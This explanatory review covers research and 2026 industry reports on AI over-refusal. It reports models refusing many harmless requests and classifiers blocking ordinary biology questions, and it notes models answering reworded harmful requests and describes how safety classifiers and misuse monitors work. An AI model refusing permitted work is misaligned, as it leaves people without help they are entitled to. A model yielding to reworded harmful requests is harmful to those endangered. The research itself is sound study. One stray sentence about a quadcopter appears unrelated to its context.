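Kim and Kim looked for the cause of over-refusal in the examples developers use to teach refusal. Most of these examples pair a harmful request with a reply that combines a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason, such as the harm that could follow. The researchers trained four small models on the same 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, changing only the form of the refusals. A model trained on reasons alone still declines to explain how to blow up a house, but it does so by saying that this is illegal and dangerous.

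The table shows results for two of the models. Each cell gives the rates on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct for harmful requests, or on XSTest and OKTest for harmless ones. Partial refusals count as refusals.

| Model and form of refusal in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, apology and reason | 2%, 2% | 61%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 2%, 6% | 29%, 40% |
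| Llama-3.1-8B, reason that names the act | 4%, 5% | 20%, 28% |
| Mistral-7B, apology and reason | 1%, 0% | 51%, 45% |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 4%, 6% | 25%, 23% |
| Mistral-7B, reason that names the act | 6%, 8% | 17%, 15% |

Removing the apology cut false refusals by 19 to 32 percentage points, and reasons that named the forbidden act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behavior is illegal") cut them further. Kim and Kim describe the models' safety as comparable. Harmful answers rose only slightly, by at most 6 points with reasons alone and 8 points with reasons that named the act. But Mistral's rate had started at almost zero, and for a request that could lead to many deaths, a few points may matter more than all the false refusals avoided. With either kind of training, the models sometimes answered reworded harmful requests, at average rates of 20% and 21% for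 Llama and 15% and 16% for Mistral.

The apology probably makes models refuse more harmless requests because it is so uniform. A model writes its reply from left to right, and if every refusal in its training starts with the same words, it can learn to produce them whenever it encounters a word like "shoot". The rest of the reply then follows from that opening. Moving the apology to the end cut Llama's refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%, and wording it in 15 different ways cut them to 45%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason for refusing, with no apology, raised refusals from 29% to 56%. The repetition of the opening sentence seems to matter at least as much as its meaning.

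Kim and Kim also tested whether models associate the apology with particular words. They added the apology only to the training replies for requests that contained one of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"), then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word. When the apology was added for "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while adding it for another word hardly affected this share. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the apology was added for any of the other four words, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

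The effect also appeared without training, when the researchers put a few example replies into Llama's instructions. Leaving the apology out of these examples reduced refusals on XSTest from 48% to 19%. The share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 4% to 6% on one test and from 3% to 6% on the other.

### Pairs that differ only in what they ask for

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. They kept the refusals and added harmless examples that closely resembled harmful requests.

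They first trained the model on refusals alone, which raised its refusal rate on the manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. The prohibition also spread far beyond politics. On three general safety tests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 0.14%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

The researchers generated training refusals by instructing the model itself to refuse each request and keeping the replies that a second model recognized as refusals. After one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (20%) had no usable refusal. Discarding them would have removed what may be the most difficult examples from the training data. The researchers tried again repeatedly with stronger instructions, which left only 79 requests without a refusal.

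They then built pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in what they ask for. One half of a pair might ask for a leaflet that misleads pensioners about a tax reform, and the other for a neutral summary of the same reform. The harmless halves supplied about 5,000 extra training examples. Training on them does not teach the model a particular answer, but penalizes it for moving away from what the original model would have written. The results on 1,539 new pairs were:

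| Training | Harmless half refused | Harmful half refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless halves | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With harmless halves | 4.16% | 87.72% |

In 1,000 such pairs, the model would refuse 288 fewer harmless requests and fail to refuse 42 more harmful ones. This change is worthwhile if one extra failure does less damage than about seven unnecessary refusals. But the failures increased by half, from 8% to 12% of the harmful requests. Safe flights near the obstacles had similarly tightened the quadcopter's warning region, but in that case conformal prediction fixed the miss rate in advance.

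The researchers also generated 11,955 harmless requests of 18 kinds with dangerous-sounding wording, which helped with different errors, mainly refusals on XSTest. When the researchers replaced answers from an outside collection with Qwen's own, refusals on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, although unsafe answers rose slightly. All of this evidence comes from one topic and mostly from one model, and other models judged the replies.

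### What current models refuse

The leading models of 2026 refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the system card (the safety test report a developer publishes with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the share of harmful requests that received an unacceptable reply rose from 0.73% to 2.16%. Almost all of the increase came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time.

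Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) similarly reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

These figures describe only the model, not the whole system a user deals with. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has separate classifiers that screen requests and replies for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for the first version of this model on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but at the same launch, Fable's classifiers blocked almost every question about biology.

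### A boundary drawn too wide on purpose

When one of Fable's classifiers flags something, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes cases that were correctly flagged, and it covers all users, though a biology student would have been switched to the weaker model far more often than a programmer.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company accepted so many false alarms. Its tests had shown that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful and useful research often look alike. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic therefore put a "safety margin" around the dangerous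 requests, which also covers requests that are very probably harmless. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

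An 85% reduction means that if the old classifier had stopped 1,000 requests, the new one would stop about 150. The figure doesn't measure how many of those 150 are harmless, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through, and a developer could achieve the same reduction just by raising the threshold. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no miss rate.

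False alarms also have a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, said that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session in cybersecurity as well. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable, so its classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5.

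Better training examples cannot teach a model to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same request, because that requires information about the person. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. Such a programme in effect supplies the missing information about who is asking. It helps only applicants who pass its check, and it relies on that check to keep attackers out.

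### One false alarm in a hundred

A developer can also let the model answer and look for misuse afterwards. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that follows each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

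The researchers compared these assessments on Claude Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, the system has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is potentially harmful. In a million conversations, the system would correctly flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000, so about 13 of every 14 flagged conversations would be harmless. A blocker with the same error rates would turn away almost 10,000 legitimate users to stop 780 harmful requests. This system flags conversations after users have received their answers, so the immediate effect of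 a false alarm is the time spent reviewing the conversation. But harmful answers have also been sent by then, and an alarm can only help prevent later ones.
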